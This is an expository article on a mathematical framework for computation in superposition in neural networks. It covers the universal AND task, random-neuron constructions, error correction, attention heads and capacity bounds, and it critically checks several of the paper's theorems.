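# Hänni, Mendel, Vaintrob and Chan's mathematical framework for computation in superposition

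## What it means to compute with more features than neurons

In computation in superposition, one layer of a neural network computes more properties of its input than it has neurons, and each neuron helps compute many of them. In early 2024, Dmitry Vaintrob, Jake Mendel and Kaarel Hänni published a mathematical account of it, *Toward A Mathematical Framework for Computation in Superposition*, on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI alignment research. Later that year, they and Lawrence Chan turned the first part of the post into a set of theorems in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel et al., 2024).

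Both texts belong to mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out from a trained network's weights and activity which algorithm it runs. This is harder because a neuron often responds to several unrelated kinds of input. Superposition is a proposed explanation, in which the network represents more properties than it has neurons, so the properties have to share neurons.

### Neurons, features and interference

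A neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds the products and a constant (the bias), and applies a nonlinear function to the sum. Here that function is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. A layer consists of d such neurons in parallel, where d is the layer's width. Their outputs, called activations, form a point in d-dimensional space.

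A feature, in this theory, is a yes-or-no property of the input, with value 1 when present and 0 when absent: "the picture contains a car", say. The working assumption is that each feature k has its own direction in activation space, the feature vector φₖ, and that the activations are the sum of the vectors of whichever features are present:

a(x) = f₁(x)φ₁ + f₂(x)φ₂ + … + fₘ(x)φₘ

To recover feature k, a later part of the network takes the dot product of a(x) with a read-off vector rₖ. If m is no larger than d, the feature vectors can all be perpendicular, and each can serve as its own read-off vector without error. If m is larger than d, some feature vectors must overlap, and the other features present then add a small error, called interference, to the reading of feature k. If the feature vectors have length 1, no two of them have a dot product larger than μ, and at most s features are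 present on any one input, then the interference is at most sμ.

It is easy to keep μ small in high-dimensional spaces. Two random directions in d dimensions typically have a dot product of about 1/√d, which is 0.01 when d is 10,000, and for any fixed tolerance the number of directions that fit grows exponentially with d. A space can therefore store many more features than it has dimensions, as long as s is small. Everything that follows assumes this condition, called sparsity.

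### What *Toy Models of Superposition* left open

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed in *Toy Models of Superposition*, a study led from the AI company Anthropic, that training can find such arrangements. They trained a small network to compress m numbers into d dimensions and then recover them through a ReLU. Each number was zero with some fixed probability and otherwise random between 0 and 1. When the numbers were rarely zero, the network kept the d most important ones and dropped the rest. When they were usually zero, it kept more than d, with some interference among them.

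Five equally important features in two dimensions, each active 5% of the time, settled into a regular pentagon. Neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart, so their unit vectors have a dot product of about 0.31. The others are 144 degrees apart, with a dot product of about −0.81. When one feature is fully on alone, two of the other four therefore get a false reading of 0.31 and two get a false reading of −0.81. The ReLU sets the negative readings to zero, and a slightly negative bias reduces the positive ones.

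All of this concerns storing and retrieving features. Elhage and colleagues gave only one example of computing with them, the absolute value. Since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), a network without superposition uses two neurons per feature, so 40 neurons cover 20 features. They trained a network with 40 neurons to compute the absolute values of 100 features, each between −1 and 1. Once the features were sparse enough, the network handled more features than it had neurons, and many neurons each responded to several features.

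That demonstration is real but narrow. Each output depends on only one input, so the network ends with as many features as it started with. The inputs also arrive one per coordinate, so the network never has to work on features that already overlap. Hänni and colleagues single out this last limitation, which they also find in the other earlier models. In *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (2024), Adler and Shavit likewise say existing work has concentrated on how a trained model encodes its features.

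One commenter on the 2024 post, a self-described vocal critic of superposition, had seen little in earlier accounts beyond a way to store and look up sparse variables, which ordinary linear algebra describes just as well. The commenter wrote that general computation on those variables would be different, and that the post had changed their mind a good deal.

### The post, the paper and the choice of AND

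Mendel and Hänni posed the framework's central problem and introduced its notions of representation, and Vaintrob found the first solution. The three described their post as a rough write-up of about four months of private notes. They released it early partly because other researchers were starting to think along the same lines. The post has a long part on attention heads, the components that move information between positions in a text, which the paper drops to go deeper on the rest. The post left open how errors build up from layer to layer, while the paper contains a proof that a network can keep them in check through very deep circuits. The paper was presented at the first Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop, at the 2024 International Conference on Machine Learning.

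The framework uses yes-or-no features and the logical AND partly because people tend to describe features this way. *Toward A Mathematical Framework for Computation in Superposition* gives the example of a car detector that combines "wheels at the bottom of the image" with "windows at the top", but notes in a footnote that simply adding the two would work about as well. The footnote gives a better example from language, a feature for Will Smith that is present when the previous word is "will" and the current one is "smith".

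The other reason is that any boolean function is a weighted sum of ANDs of various sizes. For two inputs, "x₁ or x₂" equals x₁ + x₂ − (x₁ ∧ x₂), where ∧ stands for AND, and "exactly one of x₁ and x₂" equals x₁ + x₂ − 2(x₁ ∧ x₂). So a layer that makes all the ANDs available also makes every boolean function of a few inputs available, although the number of terms can grow exponentially with the number of inputs.

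It is unclear how much of a real network's computation is boolean. Adler and Shavit think boolean logic may be a building block of more complex computations, for example in vision, where a network must detect particular combinations of features. Vaintrob, Mendel and Hänni were more cautious and acknowledged that most computations may turn out to be continuous.

### Three meanings of "represented"

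To say that a layer has computed a feature, one needs a test for the feature's being there. Hänni and colleagues compare three.

The standard test for whether the activations a(x) represent a feature is linear separability, which Hänni et al. also call weak linear representation. A feature passes if there is a read-off vector r such that r·a(x) is larger on every input with the feature than on every input without it, by any amount.

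Their own test is ε-linear representation. For every feature k there must be a read-off vector rₖ with

|rₖ·a(x) − fₖ(x)| < ε for every input x.

The reading has to land within ε of the true 0 or 1, and it has to do so always. (A constant offset is allowed in the reading, here and below.)

*Toy Models of Superposition* uses ReLU-linear representation. The readings pass through a ReLU, and the combined error over all m features only has to be small on average across inputs.

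Two features in a single dimension, one with feature vector +1 and the other with −1, show the difference between the average and the worst case. Elhage and colleagues found that their networks favoured such opposite pairs over a wide range of sparsity. The activation a is 1 when only the first feature is present, −1 when only the second is, and 0 when neither is. ReLU(a) and ReLU(−a) then recover both features perfectly. But when both features are present, the activation is again 0, and both are read as absent. If that seldom happens, the average error is tiny and the pair passes the ReLU-linear test. It fails the ε-linear test because a is the same for "both" and "neither", so any function of a must be off by at least 1/2 in one of those cases. The ReLU reading also needs m neurons, one per feature, which cancels the saving expected from superposition. A linear reading needs no neurons,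 because the next layer's weights can perform it.

The paper's objection to plain separability is that separable features do not compose. Theorem 9 gives an example using the square of points (x₁, x₂) with both coordinates between −1 and 1. Feature f₁ is present when x₁ > 0 and f₂ when x₂ > 0, so each coordinate separates its own feature. The theorem states that no ReLU layer, however wide, makes f₁ ∧ f₂ linearly separable.

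As stated, this is wrong. The smaller of the two coordinates is positive exactly when both are, and

min(x₁, x₂) = x₂ − ReLU(x₂ − x₁).

Since x₂ = ReLU(x₂) − ReLU(−x₂), a layer of three neurons supplies everything the formula needs, and the AND is separable after all. The proof sketch does establish a weaker result. The points (δ, 1) and (−δ, 1) are only 2δ apart, yet the AND is 1 at the first and 0 at the second. Any given layer and read-off vector can stretch distances by at most some fixed factor K, so the two readings differ by at most 2Kδ. An ε-linear reading with ε below 1/2 would require them to differ by more than 1 − 2ε, which is impossible for small enough δ.

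The corrected example still supports Hänni, Mendel, Vaintrob and Chan's choice. Separability can survive a layer, but it guarantees no minimum gap between "present" and "absent", and a gap that can be arbitrarily small is no use in a network where every reading carries interference.

Features that pass the ε-linear test do compose, which is the content of Theorem 10. The constants in the paper's sketch are loose, but a single neuron is enough to show the point for AND. Feed it both readings and a bias of −1:

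ReLU(r₁·a + r₂·a − 1)

Each reading is off by less than ε, so the sum is off by less than 2ε. A ReLU never enlarges an error, so the output is within 2ε of the true AND. Doubling the error bound once is harmless, but repeated doubling over many layers would make the output unreliable.

### The universal AND task

Hänni et al. define a problem called universal AND, or U-AND. The input is a list b of m boolean features, at most s of which are present. The task is to find a single ReLU layer, with as few neurons as possible, whose activations ε-linearly represent bₖ ∧ bₗ for every pair of features k and l. This means each of the m(m−1)/2 pairs needs a read-off vector that gives the pair's AND to within ε on every allowed input. Each input feature has its own coordinate in the basic version, while in a harder version the inputs are already in superposition, as they would be if an earlier layer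 had produced them.

The read-off vectors represent information that later components could read if it were useful. They are not a further layer of the network, and Vaintrob, Mendel and Hänni say they do not expect any practical network to contain a layer with one output per pair.

There is an obvious solution, which gives each pair its own neuron:

ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)

The sum inside the ReLU is −1 when neither feature is present and 0 when one is, so the output is 0 in both cases. When both are present, the sum and the output are 1. The answer is exact and does not depend on sparsity. However, this method needs a neuron for every pair, which is m(m−1)/2 neurons for m features, or 499,500 for a thousand. If at most five features are present at once, at most ten of those neurons have a nonzero output.

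A better solution can exploit this idleness. Hänni and colleagues prove that, for fixed s and ε, a width that grows only as a power of log m is enough in the basic version. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi and colleagues, 2026) presents the construction as one where the sharing of neurons is explicit. Sharing is harder to establish in a network that has only been observed. *The Ball and the Box* (2026) points out that several mechanisms are compatible with a width far below the number of features, so counting dimensions is not enough to identify computation in superposition.

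### Are the ANDs already in the input?

The basic version of U-AND can be satisfied without any neurons, by reading (x₁ + x₂)/2 − 1/4 directly from the input. The result is −1/4 when neither feature is present, 1/4 when one is and 3/4 when both are. Every reading is within 1/4 of the correct value, and a threshold at 1/2 separates the case where both features are present from the others. A sceptic can therefore object that U-AND is a weak requirement, because the ANDs could already be read from the input and the layer only made the readings more accurate.

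*Toward A Mathematical Framework for Computation in Superposition* answers this objection using the fact that no linear function can approximate the AND of two bits with a maximum error below 1/4. For any linear function L, with or without an offset, L(1,1) + L(0,0) = L(1,0) + L(0,1). If the largest error is e, the left side is at least 1 − 2e and the right side is at most 2e, so e is at least 1/4.

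An error of that size is too large if later computation depends on the result. Suppose a later layer needs the sum of two ANDs, (x₁ ∧ x₂) + (x₃ ∧ x₄). The best linear approximation is (x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ − 1)/2, which treats all four variables alike and so loses the information about which ones were paired. It gives 1/2 both when only x₁ and x₂ are present and when only x₁ and x₃ are, although the correct values are 1 and 0. More generally, errors of the same sign add up, so a sum of k ANDs requires an ε below roughly 1/k. Reducing the error that far takes a nonlinear step, because adding more linear steps only produces another linear function.

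Vaintrob, Mendel and Hänni count a feature as computed if the next component can access its value through its own linear step. A nonlinear probe can access more. For example, ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) extracts the AND from the raw input without error, and they grant some truth to the objection that anything so easy to extract is almost there already. But a probe with all of GPT-3's layers could extract from the input words anything that can be read from GPT-3's last layer. Everything a deterministic network computes is a function of its input, so the presence of the information cannot be the test of whether the network has computed something. They admit that their case for the linear test is not especially strong. They expect that under a more permissive test, the same layer or a close variant would still count as computing a large number of new features, but these would be more complicated than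 pairwise ANDs.

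## Computing every pairwise AND in a single layer

### Neurons with random lists of features

Hänni and colleagues avoid the idle neurons of the one-per-pair solution by letting each neuron serve many pairs. In their solution to the basic version of U-AND, the weight from a feature to a neuron is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, independently for every feature and neuron, and all biases are −1. Each neuron thus has a random list of features, the ones with weight 1, and outputs

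ReLU(number of listed features present − 1).

A neuron outputs 0 unless at least two of its listed features are present. No neuron is dedicated to a single pair, so the AND of features k and l has to be computed as an average over the neurons that list both. Its read-off vector gives those neurons equal weight and all others zero weight.

Theorem 1 sets p = log²m/√d. Both members of a pair are on a given neuron's list with probability p², so each pair has about p²d = log⁴m neurons. Any third feature is on roughly a fraction p of those neurons' lists. The error comes entirely from these extra features, and at most s features are assumed to be present.

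- If both k and l are present, each of the pair's neurons outputs 1, plus 1 for every other present feature on its list. There are at most s − 2 others, so the average is too high by up to about (s − 2)p.
- If only one of the two is present, each neuron outputs the number of other present features on its list. The reading should be 0, but it can reach about (s − 1)p.
- If neither is present, a neuron needs two other present features on its list before it outputs anything. At most s(s − 1)/2 pairs of features could do this, each on about p² of the lists, so the reading stays below about s²p²/2.

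For small p, the error is largest when one feature is present. This error is less than sp = s·log²m/√d, and setting that bound equal to ε gives a width of d = s²log⁴m/ε². Hänni and colleagues use a looser error bound, log⁴m/√d for fixed s, which gives d = O(log⁸m/ε²).

These estimates are averages, but ε-linear representation requires a small error for every pair on every allowed input, so each pair gets log⁴m neurons rather than a constant number. *Toward A Mathematical Framework for Computation in Superposition* calculates that the chance of a given pair having at least log³m neurons more or fewer than expected is at most 2exp(−log²m/3). This bound shrinks faster than any fixed power of 1/m, and there are fewer than m³ pairs and triples, so for large m a random draw almost certainly works for all of them at once.

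### A worked example

For example, suppose there are m = 1,000 features and d = 10,000 neurons, with p = 0.05 and three features present. There are 499,500 pairwise ANDs, about 50 times the number of neurons. Each neuron takes input from about 50 features, and each pair of features shares about 25 neurons. The average reading for a pair is 1.05 when both features are present, 0.10 when one is, and 0.007 when neither is. On a typical input, a threshold of 1/2 would easily separate the first case from the other two.

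Three given features share 1.25 neurons on average, but the worst of the 166 million triples share about a dozen. In the worst cases, a third feature appears on the lists of about half of a pair's neurons. If that feature and only one member of the pair are present, the readout for the pair's AND is about 0.5 instead of 0. A purely linear readout of the input has a smaller error, 1/4, and uses no neurons. A guarantee for every input requires enough neurons per pair to rule out such coincidences, which is why the neuron count includes logarithmic factors.

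The values in this example do not follow the theorem's formula. With natural logarithms, log²m/√d would be 0.48, and a pair with one member present would read about 0.95. The theorem describes what happens as m grows without limit, and m = 1,000 is far too small for it to apply. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* makes the same point with a million features, for which log₂⁸m is about 2.5 × 10¹⁰ before dividing by ε². Using one neuron per pair would take 5 × 10¹¹ neurons. Ignoring the unknown constants in both bounds, the stated bound with ε = 0.1 therefore requires five times as many neurons as using one per pair, while the tighter log⁴m bound requires far fewer, about 1.6 × 10⁷. Vaintrob, Mendel and Hänni expected that any real network doing something similar would have to differ in important ways to keep its errors low at a realistic width.

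One could equally describe such a layer neuron by neuron instead of in terms of ANDs, as 10,000 counters that each respond to two or more features from a list. In the example, this takes about 500,000 list entries, while naming the neurons for every pair takes about 12.5 million. The post acknowledges that the neuron description is shorter, and that it would be better if the lists formed natural families, for instance if any two features from one list indicated a dog. The post favors the description in terms of ANDs when the lists have no such meaning and later parts of the network read individual pairs.

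### Inputs that are already in superposition

For the harder version of U-AND, where the input features already overlap, the paper gives three different answers for the required width. Ignoring powers of the logarithm, the required width is about m^(2/3) in the abstract and about √m in Theorem 2, while Corollary 4 allows m to be any fixed power of d. These results rest on different arguments, one of which does not work as printed.

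The post gets the m^(2/3) rate by adapting the random lists. The layer now receives the activations a(x), so it has to replace each input xₖ with the reading φₖ·a(x). A neuron's weight vector becomes the sum of the feature vectors on its list. If one feature is present and the neuron does not list it, each of the roughly pm features it does list still adds interference of about 1/√d with random sign, for a total of about √(pm/d). Once this total approaches 1, neurons respond when they should not, so pm must stay below d. Since p is about 1/√d, this means m must be below d^(3/2), or d above m^(2/3).

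Theorem 2 uses the same construction, but careful tracking of the errors does not give a width of √m, contrary to its proof sketch. With m = d², each neuron would connect to about d^(3/2) features, and their combined interference would be about d^(1/4), which grows with the width d instead of shrinking.

The paper's appendix derives the √m rate differently, as Corollary 13 of a theorem about a chosen set of ANDs. In that construction, each chosen pair gets its own random group of neurons, so the layer need not rely on chance overlaps between lists. The corollary keeps only √m of the features and covers all of the roughly m/2 pairs among them. But even by the most favourable estimate in either text, d neurons can handle only about d² chosen pairs, so the √m remaining features would need about √m neurons. That is about one neuron per feature, rather than the square root of the number of features.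 A width of √m is plausible for computing about m selected ANDs, but the proofs do not establish it for all pairs of m features. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* repeats the rate without this qualification.

### From squares to random weights

Corollary 4 avoids the problem because it does without lists. The idea is easiest to see with neurons that square their input instead of applying a ReLU. Give every neuron independent random weights with mean zero. If features k and l are both present, a neuron with weights wₖ and wₗ outputs

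(wₖ + wₗ + z)²,

where z is the contribution of the other present features. The expansion contains the term 2wₖwₗ. Now multiply each neuron's output by wₖwₗ and average over all neurons. This term becomes 2wₖ²wₗ², which is never negative, while everything else has a random sign and averages out to about zero. If either feature is absent, the term is missing and the whole average is about zero. The average, suitably scaled, is therefore the AND.

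Vaintrob, Mendel and Hänni first used squares more explicitly. A layer of d squaring neurons can compute every quadratic function of √d coordinates, because xy = ((x + y)² − (x − y)²)/4. One of these functions is the product (φₖ·a)(φₗ·a), which is close to 1 when both features are present and close to 0 otherwise. The number of nearly perpendicular feature vectors that fit in √d dimensions grows exponentially with √d, so m can exceed any power of d. In their ReLU construction, m reached only d^(3/2). They found the gap surprising, since the choice of nonlinear function usually matters less, and listed it as an open problem.

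Theorem 3 extends the idea to ReLU neurons for the basic version of the task. It states that in a layer with random Gaussian weights and no bias, much like an untrained network, a width of about 1/ε² is enough to make every AND readable, again up to powers of the logarithm. The read-off vector for a pair has a positive entry for each neuron where wₖ and wₗ have the same sign, and an equally large negative entry where they differ.

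This works because two weights of the same sign reinforce each other, so the sum inside the ReLU varies more, which raises the ReLU's average output. For weights with variance 1 and only the pair present, neurons with matching signs output 0.80 on average and the others 0.33, and the difference between the two groups is the signal. If feature l is absent, the sign of wₗ doesn't affect the neuron's output, and the two groups cancel. With 10,000 neurons and three features present, as in the earlier example, chance differences between neurons would typically shift such a reading by about 0.07.

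The sketch has a gap here. When a third feature is present along with the pair, the two averages become 0.86 and 0.52, and the difference drops from 0.47 to 0.34. A read-off vector scaled to give 1 in this case gives 1.39 when the pair is alone. The argument therefore covers inputs with a fixed number of features present, while Theorem 3 claims the result for every number up to s. (Squares do not have this problem, since their signal does not depend on z.)

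Theorem 14 extends the result to inputs in superposition and states the missing condition, that all input vectors must have nearly the same length. The weight of feature k into a neuron is now the dot product of φₖ with the neuron's random weight vector. Only the s present features contribute to a neuron's input, however large m is, so interference does not add up across all m features. Overlaps between the feature vectors shift the averages by only about 1/√d. For inputs with exactly s features present, Corollary 4 gives a final error of about 1/√d, up to logarithms, when s is fixed and m is any fixed power of d. To allow the number of present features to vary, Hänni and colleagues put two further layers in front, which bring every input to the same length by adding a random vector of the right size.

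For inputs with exactly s features, Corollary 4 therefore implies the width claimed in Theorem 2 and even much smaller widths. It also closes most of the gap between ReLU and squares. The m^(2/3) in the abstract is a limit on networks built from random lists, not on the task itself.

Hänni and colleagues had some experimental evidence before they had the proof. In the discussion under their post, they described training a narrow one-layer network on U-AND, and another on the same task with XOR (exactly one of the two features is present) in place of AND. They then replaced the first layer with fresh random weights, froze it, and trained only the read-off vectors. In a test with 100 features and 100 neurons, the errors were about as small as with a trained first layer. They called this weak evidence because they were unsure how small an error should count as success. Some errors were still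 above 1/4, which is the error a linear reading of the input achieves for AND. The XOR result is harder to dismiss, because no linear reading of the input achieves an error below 1/2 for XOR.

### XOR and what a probe can show

The XOR of x and y equals x + y − 2(x ∧ y), so a layer that makes every pairwise AND readable also gives every pairwise XOR a read-off vector, provided x and y remain readable alongside the layer's output. They can in a transformer, because it adds each layer's output to its input. The error in reading an XOR is at most twice the error in reading the AND, plus any error in reading x and y.

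This bears on a puzzle about language models. Researchers often test whether a model represents a property by training a linear probe, a simple classifier that tries to predict the property from the model's activations. In *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features* (2024), Sam Marks set out to refute the suggestion that such probes can recover the XOR of two unrelated features from a language model. Marks gave LLaMA-2-13B statements such as "Alice: The city of Turin is not in Italy." Each began with "Alice" or "Bob", and half contained "not". A model has no obvious reason to compute whether exactly one of "Alice" and "not" appears, yet a probe on the activations of layer 14 predicted it almost perfectly. Marks found the same with every other pair of features tried.

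XOR is the informative case because if x and y are readable, a probe can classify their AND by checking whether x + y is large. For XOR, a probe using only x and y can get at most three of the four combinations right, for instance by predicting "at least one". That gives 75% accuracy when the combinations are equally common. One commenter who tried a similar experiment on another model got only up to 75% on XOR, no better than this baseline, but described the result as preliminary.

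Hänni and colleagues suggest that Theorem 3 could explain what Marks saw. If random layers already make ANDs readable, the XORs may be present without the model having learned to compute them. One of Marks's controls counts against the simplest form of this explanation. Marks shuffled the weights within each part of the model, which destroys what the model has learned but keeps the weights' overall statistics. Probes could still detect "Alice" and "not", but their accuracy on the XOR of the two no longer rose above the 75% baseline. Marks favored a different explanation, in which the trained model computes many useful features that correlate with combinations of the two, and the probe adds up these weak signals.

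The control does not contradict the theorem, though. The theorem's read-off vectors come directly from the weights, while Marks had to learn probe directions from about 2,400 statements in a 5,120-dimensional space. The signal for any one pair also weakens as more features are present, roughly as 1/√s. Another commenter's test is consistent with this. In ten random ReLU layers, a probe recovered the XOR only when the input contained many copies of each feature, which strengthens the signal. It is still unclear how much of Marks's result comes from random mixing and how much from training.

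Whatever the answer, a successful probe does not show that a network uses the feature it detects, because nothing in a random layer's later computation relies on the half a million ANDs that one could read from it. Hänni and colleagues give the same warning even for a probe whose direction also explains most of the variance, say 80%. To show that the feature is used, one has to examine the rest of the network, for instance by changing the activations along that direction and checking whether the output changes as it should if the network uses the feature.

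## Deep circuits, attention heads and the limits on capacity

Most computations in a network run over many layers, but the one-layer construction cannot simply be repeated, partly because it can produce more features than the next layer can accept. A layer that takes 10,000 features makes about 50 million ANDs readable, while a random-list layer with 10,000 neurons can accept only about d^1.5, or one million, overlapping features as input. The number of features present at once also grows. Five present features give 10 true ANDs, the next layer turns those into 45, and the one after that into 990, so sparsity soon disappears.

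The other reason is that each round of ANDs can double the error. An error that starts at 0.01 could pass 1/2 after six layers, and a threshold can then no longer separate present features from absent ones.

### Computing only the chosen ANDs

Hänni's remedy for the growing number of outputs is to compute only the ANDs that the next layer needs, an idea already in the 2024 post. Each chosen pair of features, or gate, gets its own random set of about log⁴m neurons, and each of those neurons has both features on its list. The bias is −1 as before, and the read-off vector averages over the gate's set.

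Each neuron's list of features can be much shorter than in universal AND, because the two features of a gate are certain to appear on a list together. Interference still limits each list to about d features, so d neurons have room for about d² list entries and therefore about d² gates, ignoring logarithmic factors. Features that belong to no gate take up no room, because they aren't on any list.

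A feature that belongs to very many gates ends up on most neurons' lists. Whenever it is present, any other feature on those neurons' lists can make them fire by mistake. Hänni and colleagues handle this in Theorem 11 by treating features as points in a graph and gates as lines between them, then splitting the graph into a small number of more regular parts. Within a part, each heavily used feature gets its own block of neurons, so no two of them share neurons. The features paired with it get random sets of neurons inside that block.

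The printed proof relies on an inductive argument for the splitting that the appendix mentions but does not give, and the sentence introducing that argument is unfinished. The theorem's condition on the incoming error also seems to contain a misprint. It requires ε²·m·d·√(d/s) to be small, which is impossible for features in superposition because their reading error is at least about 1/√d. Dividing by d instead of multiplying gives ε²·m/√(ds), which matches the rest of the proof.

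### The error-correction layer

To stop errors from growing, Hänni and colleagues insert a layer that returns the same features with less interference. They build it from a random code in Theorem 21. Each feature gets a codeword of d entries, where each entry is +1 with probability 1/(2√(ds)), −1 with the same probability, and 0 otherwise. A codeword therefore has about √(d/s) nonzero entries, and each coordinate belongs to about m/√(ds) codewords.

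1. It reads every feature with the old read-off vectors. Each reading is within ε of 0 or 1.
2. It multiplies each feature's codeword by that feature's reading and adds up the results. Both steps are linear, so a single d × d matrix performs them together.
3. It rounds every coordinate of the sum to the nearest whole number from −2 to 2.

If the readings were exact, each coordinate of the sum would be a whole number, so rounding removes any error smaller than 1/3. Eight ReLUs per coordinate can do the rounding. The function 3·ReLU(x − 1/3) − 3·ReLU(x − 2/3) is 0 up to 1/3, rises to 1 at 2/3 and stays there. Four such steps, shifted and mirrored, add up to a staircase that is flat within 1/3 of each whole number from −2 to 2.

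The new read-off vector for a feature is its codeword, suitably scaled. Successful rounding removes the old errors completely. The remaining error comes from codewords that happen to share coordinates, and is about √(s/d), up to logarithmic factors.

The rounding works only if the incoming errors are small enough. Each coordinate collects about m/√(ds) of them with random signs, for a total of about

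ε·√(m/√(ds)).

For fixed s, this stays below 1/3 as long as ε is below roughly d^(1/4)/√m. Since ε cannot be much smaller than 1/√d, there is a solution only if √m is below about d^(3/4), which means m is below about d^1.5.

At realistic sizes, the layer has little margin for error. With a million coordinates and two million features, four of them present, each codeword has about 500 nonzero entries and each coordinate belongs to about 1,000 codewords. Reading errors of 0.002 shift a coordinate by about 0.06, which rounding removes. Errors of 0.01 shift it by about 0.3, and many coordinates round to the wrong number. On the output side, an absent feature's codeword shares about one entry with the four present codewords, which causes an error of 1/500, or 0.002. At this size the layer can keep a typical error of 0.002 from growing but hardly reduces it, because the theorem's improvement appears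 only as d grows.

### Circuits of any reasonable depth

Alternating AND layers with error-correction layers gives the paper's main result, Theorem 8. A network of width Õ(m^(2/3)s²) and depth 2L can emulate a boolean circuit with m gates in each layer and depth L, provided L grows no faster than some power of m. The network gives an ε-linear representation of the circuit's outputs on all but a negligible fraction of the inputs for which the circuit is s-sparse. For fixed s, there are at most about m^s such inputs, few enough that some choice of the random weights works for all of them, as Hänni and colleagues show elsewhere in the appendix.

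Sparsity is the more serious restriction. At most s values may be 1 in every layer of the circuit, including the intermediate ones. This rules out a circuit that negates many rarely present features, because the negations are almost always 1. The required width also grows with s². For a million features and s = 5, m^(2/3)s² is 250,000, so the network is at best a quarter as wide as the circuit, before counting constants and logarithms.

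Theorem 6 instead compresses a shallow circuit into one layer. With a bias of −(n − 1) instead of −1, a neuron fires only if at least n of its listed features are present, so the same averaging yields ANDs of n features. Each output of a depth-L circuit with two-input gates depends on at most 2^L inputs and is a weighted sum of ANDs of up to that many features. The layer needs one block of neurons for each size of AND, from 2 to 2^L, so its width grows exponentially with depth. A circuit of depth five needs 31 blocks. The errors of the ANDs in a sum can also add up.

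The theorem gives a width of Õ(√m) for this, but that rate comes from Theorem 2, whose proof does not support it. Larger ANDs make the problem harder for random lists, because the lists must be longer for those of n features to still overlap by chance. The interference argument then works only for m up to about d^(1 + 1/n).

### Pairs of features in attention heads

The 2024 post applies similar reasoning to attention heads. A head compares two positions in a text, a query position t and a key position s, and computes a score that determines how much t takes from s. With a(t) and a(s) for the activations at the two positions, the score is

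a(s)ᵀ W a(t),

where W is the query-key matrix. It is a square matrix of size d_resid, the width of the activations that run through the transformer, but its rank is at most d_head, the much smaller internal width of the head.

In Vaintrob, Mendel and Hänni's task, an attention head's score should equal the number of feature pairs present from a given list. Each pair has one feature at the key position and one at the query position. For example, a head might attend to a position with the feature "first name" when the current position has the feature "surname expected".

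Checking for a single pair of features (f, g) takes a rank-one matrix, f gᵀ, which multiplies the reading of f at the key position by the reading of g at the query position. If the features are perpendicular, the sum of one such matrix per pair gives an exact count of the pairs present. Since an attention head's matrix has rank at most d_head, this method can in general handle only d_head pairs.

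The post's construction first adds up the matrices for the whole list, which can give a rank far above the limit of d_head. It then multiplies the sum by a random projection onto d_head dimensions, scaled up so that a listed pair still contributes about 1. The projection adds noise, because each absent pair now contributes about 1/√(d_resid·d_head) with random sign. For a list of B pairs, the total noise is about √(B/(d_resid·d_head)), which stays below 1 until B reaches d_resid × d_head.

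With d_resid = 4,096 and d_head = 128, the limit rises from 128 pairs to 524,288. That figure leaves out logarithms and constants, and with that many pairs the noise is as large as the signal. Keeping typical noise to 0.1 lowers the limit to about 5,200 pairs, which is still forty times the rank of 128. Each feature can also belong to at most about d_head pairs, because the noise is larger when one member of a pair is present.

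One commenter objected that attention heads rarely need a precise count. The softmax, which turns scores into shares of attention, mostly picks out the highest score, so a solution that uses fewer dimensions may be enough. For example, a head could find an earlier copy of the current word by placing all words around a circle and comparing angles, which takes two dimensions however large the vocabulary is. The reply was that this works because each position holds only one word. When several features can be present at once, the head has to distinguish them, and that again requires nearly perpendicular directions.

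The limit does not apply to some lists of feature pairs. If the head checks whether the same feature is present at both positions, a scaled random projection is enough to check every feature at once, and the number of features can be exponentially large. The same holds if one linear map turns each query feature into its key partner. Vaintrob, Mendel and Hänni concede that if heads mostly use such regularities, describing them as lists of memorized pairs may be counterproductive.

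### A counting limit

The number of gates in a layer, d², and the number of pairs in a head, d_resid × d_head, are each roughly the number of weights available. *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* explains why one cannot expect many more. Suppose that one architecture must be able to compute any of N functions, with only its parameters determining which one it computes. Different functions need different parameter settings, so for almost all of the functions, the parameters must take at least log₂ N bits to describe. Otherwise one could compress arbitrary messages by encoding them as parameters.

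Adler and Shavit apply this to networks that compute m′ pairwise ANDs in a prescribed order. Even a fixed set of pairs can be ordered in m′! ways, and log₂(m′!) grows like m′ log m′. For a million ANDs, log₂(m′!) is about 18.5 million bits. At eight bits each, that is 2.3 million parameters, or one square weight matrix of width about 1,500.

A network with a fixed number of d × d matrices and a fixed number of bits per parameter needs a width of at least about √(m′ log m′) to compute m′ features. So d neurons can compute at most O(d²/log d) features, although they can store exponentially many. The limit on computation holds for any activation function, not just ReLU.

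The bound still holds if the network is allowed to make mistakes on any fixed fraction, below one half, of the test inputs. Adler and Shavit choose those inputs so that each makes exactly one of the listed ANDs true. Most inputs with two features present make none of the ANDs true, so a network that always answered 0 would be right on nearly all inputs of that kind.

This proof relies heavily on counting different orders of the same outputs separately. If only the set of ANDs matters, the requirement for error-free networks falls to about m′ log₂(m(m − 1)/(2m′)) bits. That is still about m′ log m when the chosen ANDs cover a small fraction of all pairs, but it falls to zero when they cover every pair, because there is only one such set.

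This is why universal AND needs a width that grows only as a power of log m, far below √(m′ log m′). The task is the same for every network with m inputs, so the layer's weights do not have to encode a particular list of ANDs and can even be random. The information that distinguishes the ANDs is in the read-off vectors, which form a table with m′ rows that does not count towards the width. Once a later d-neuron layer has to use a particular list of ANDs, its weights must contain that information, and the bound applies.

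It is less clear what the bound implies for one trained model, which computes a single function. Adler and Shavit reply that training must be able to produce many different functions from the same architecture. They suggest that shuffling the words of a training corpus in different ways might yield enough distinct functions to prove a bound for language models, but they do not give a proof.

### A nearly matching construction

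The same paper, from the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations, also gives a construction that comes close to the lower bound. It uses O(√m′ log m′) neurons per layer, which is within a factor of √(log m′) of the bound, and a constant number of layers for each round of ANDs. Its inputs and outputs are both in superposition. The outputs are exactly 0 or 1, so error does not accumulate, however many rounds are chained together. A random draw of the weights can fail, but one can test it on every pair of inputs and redraw if necessary.

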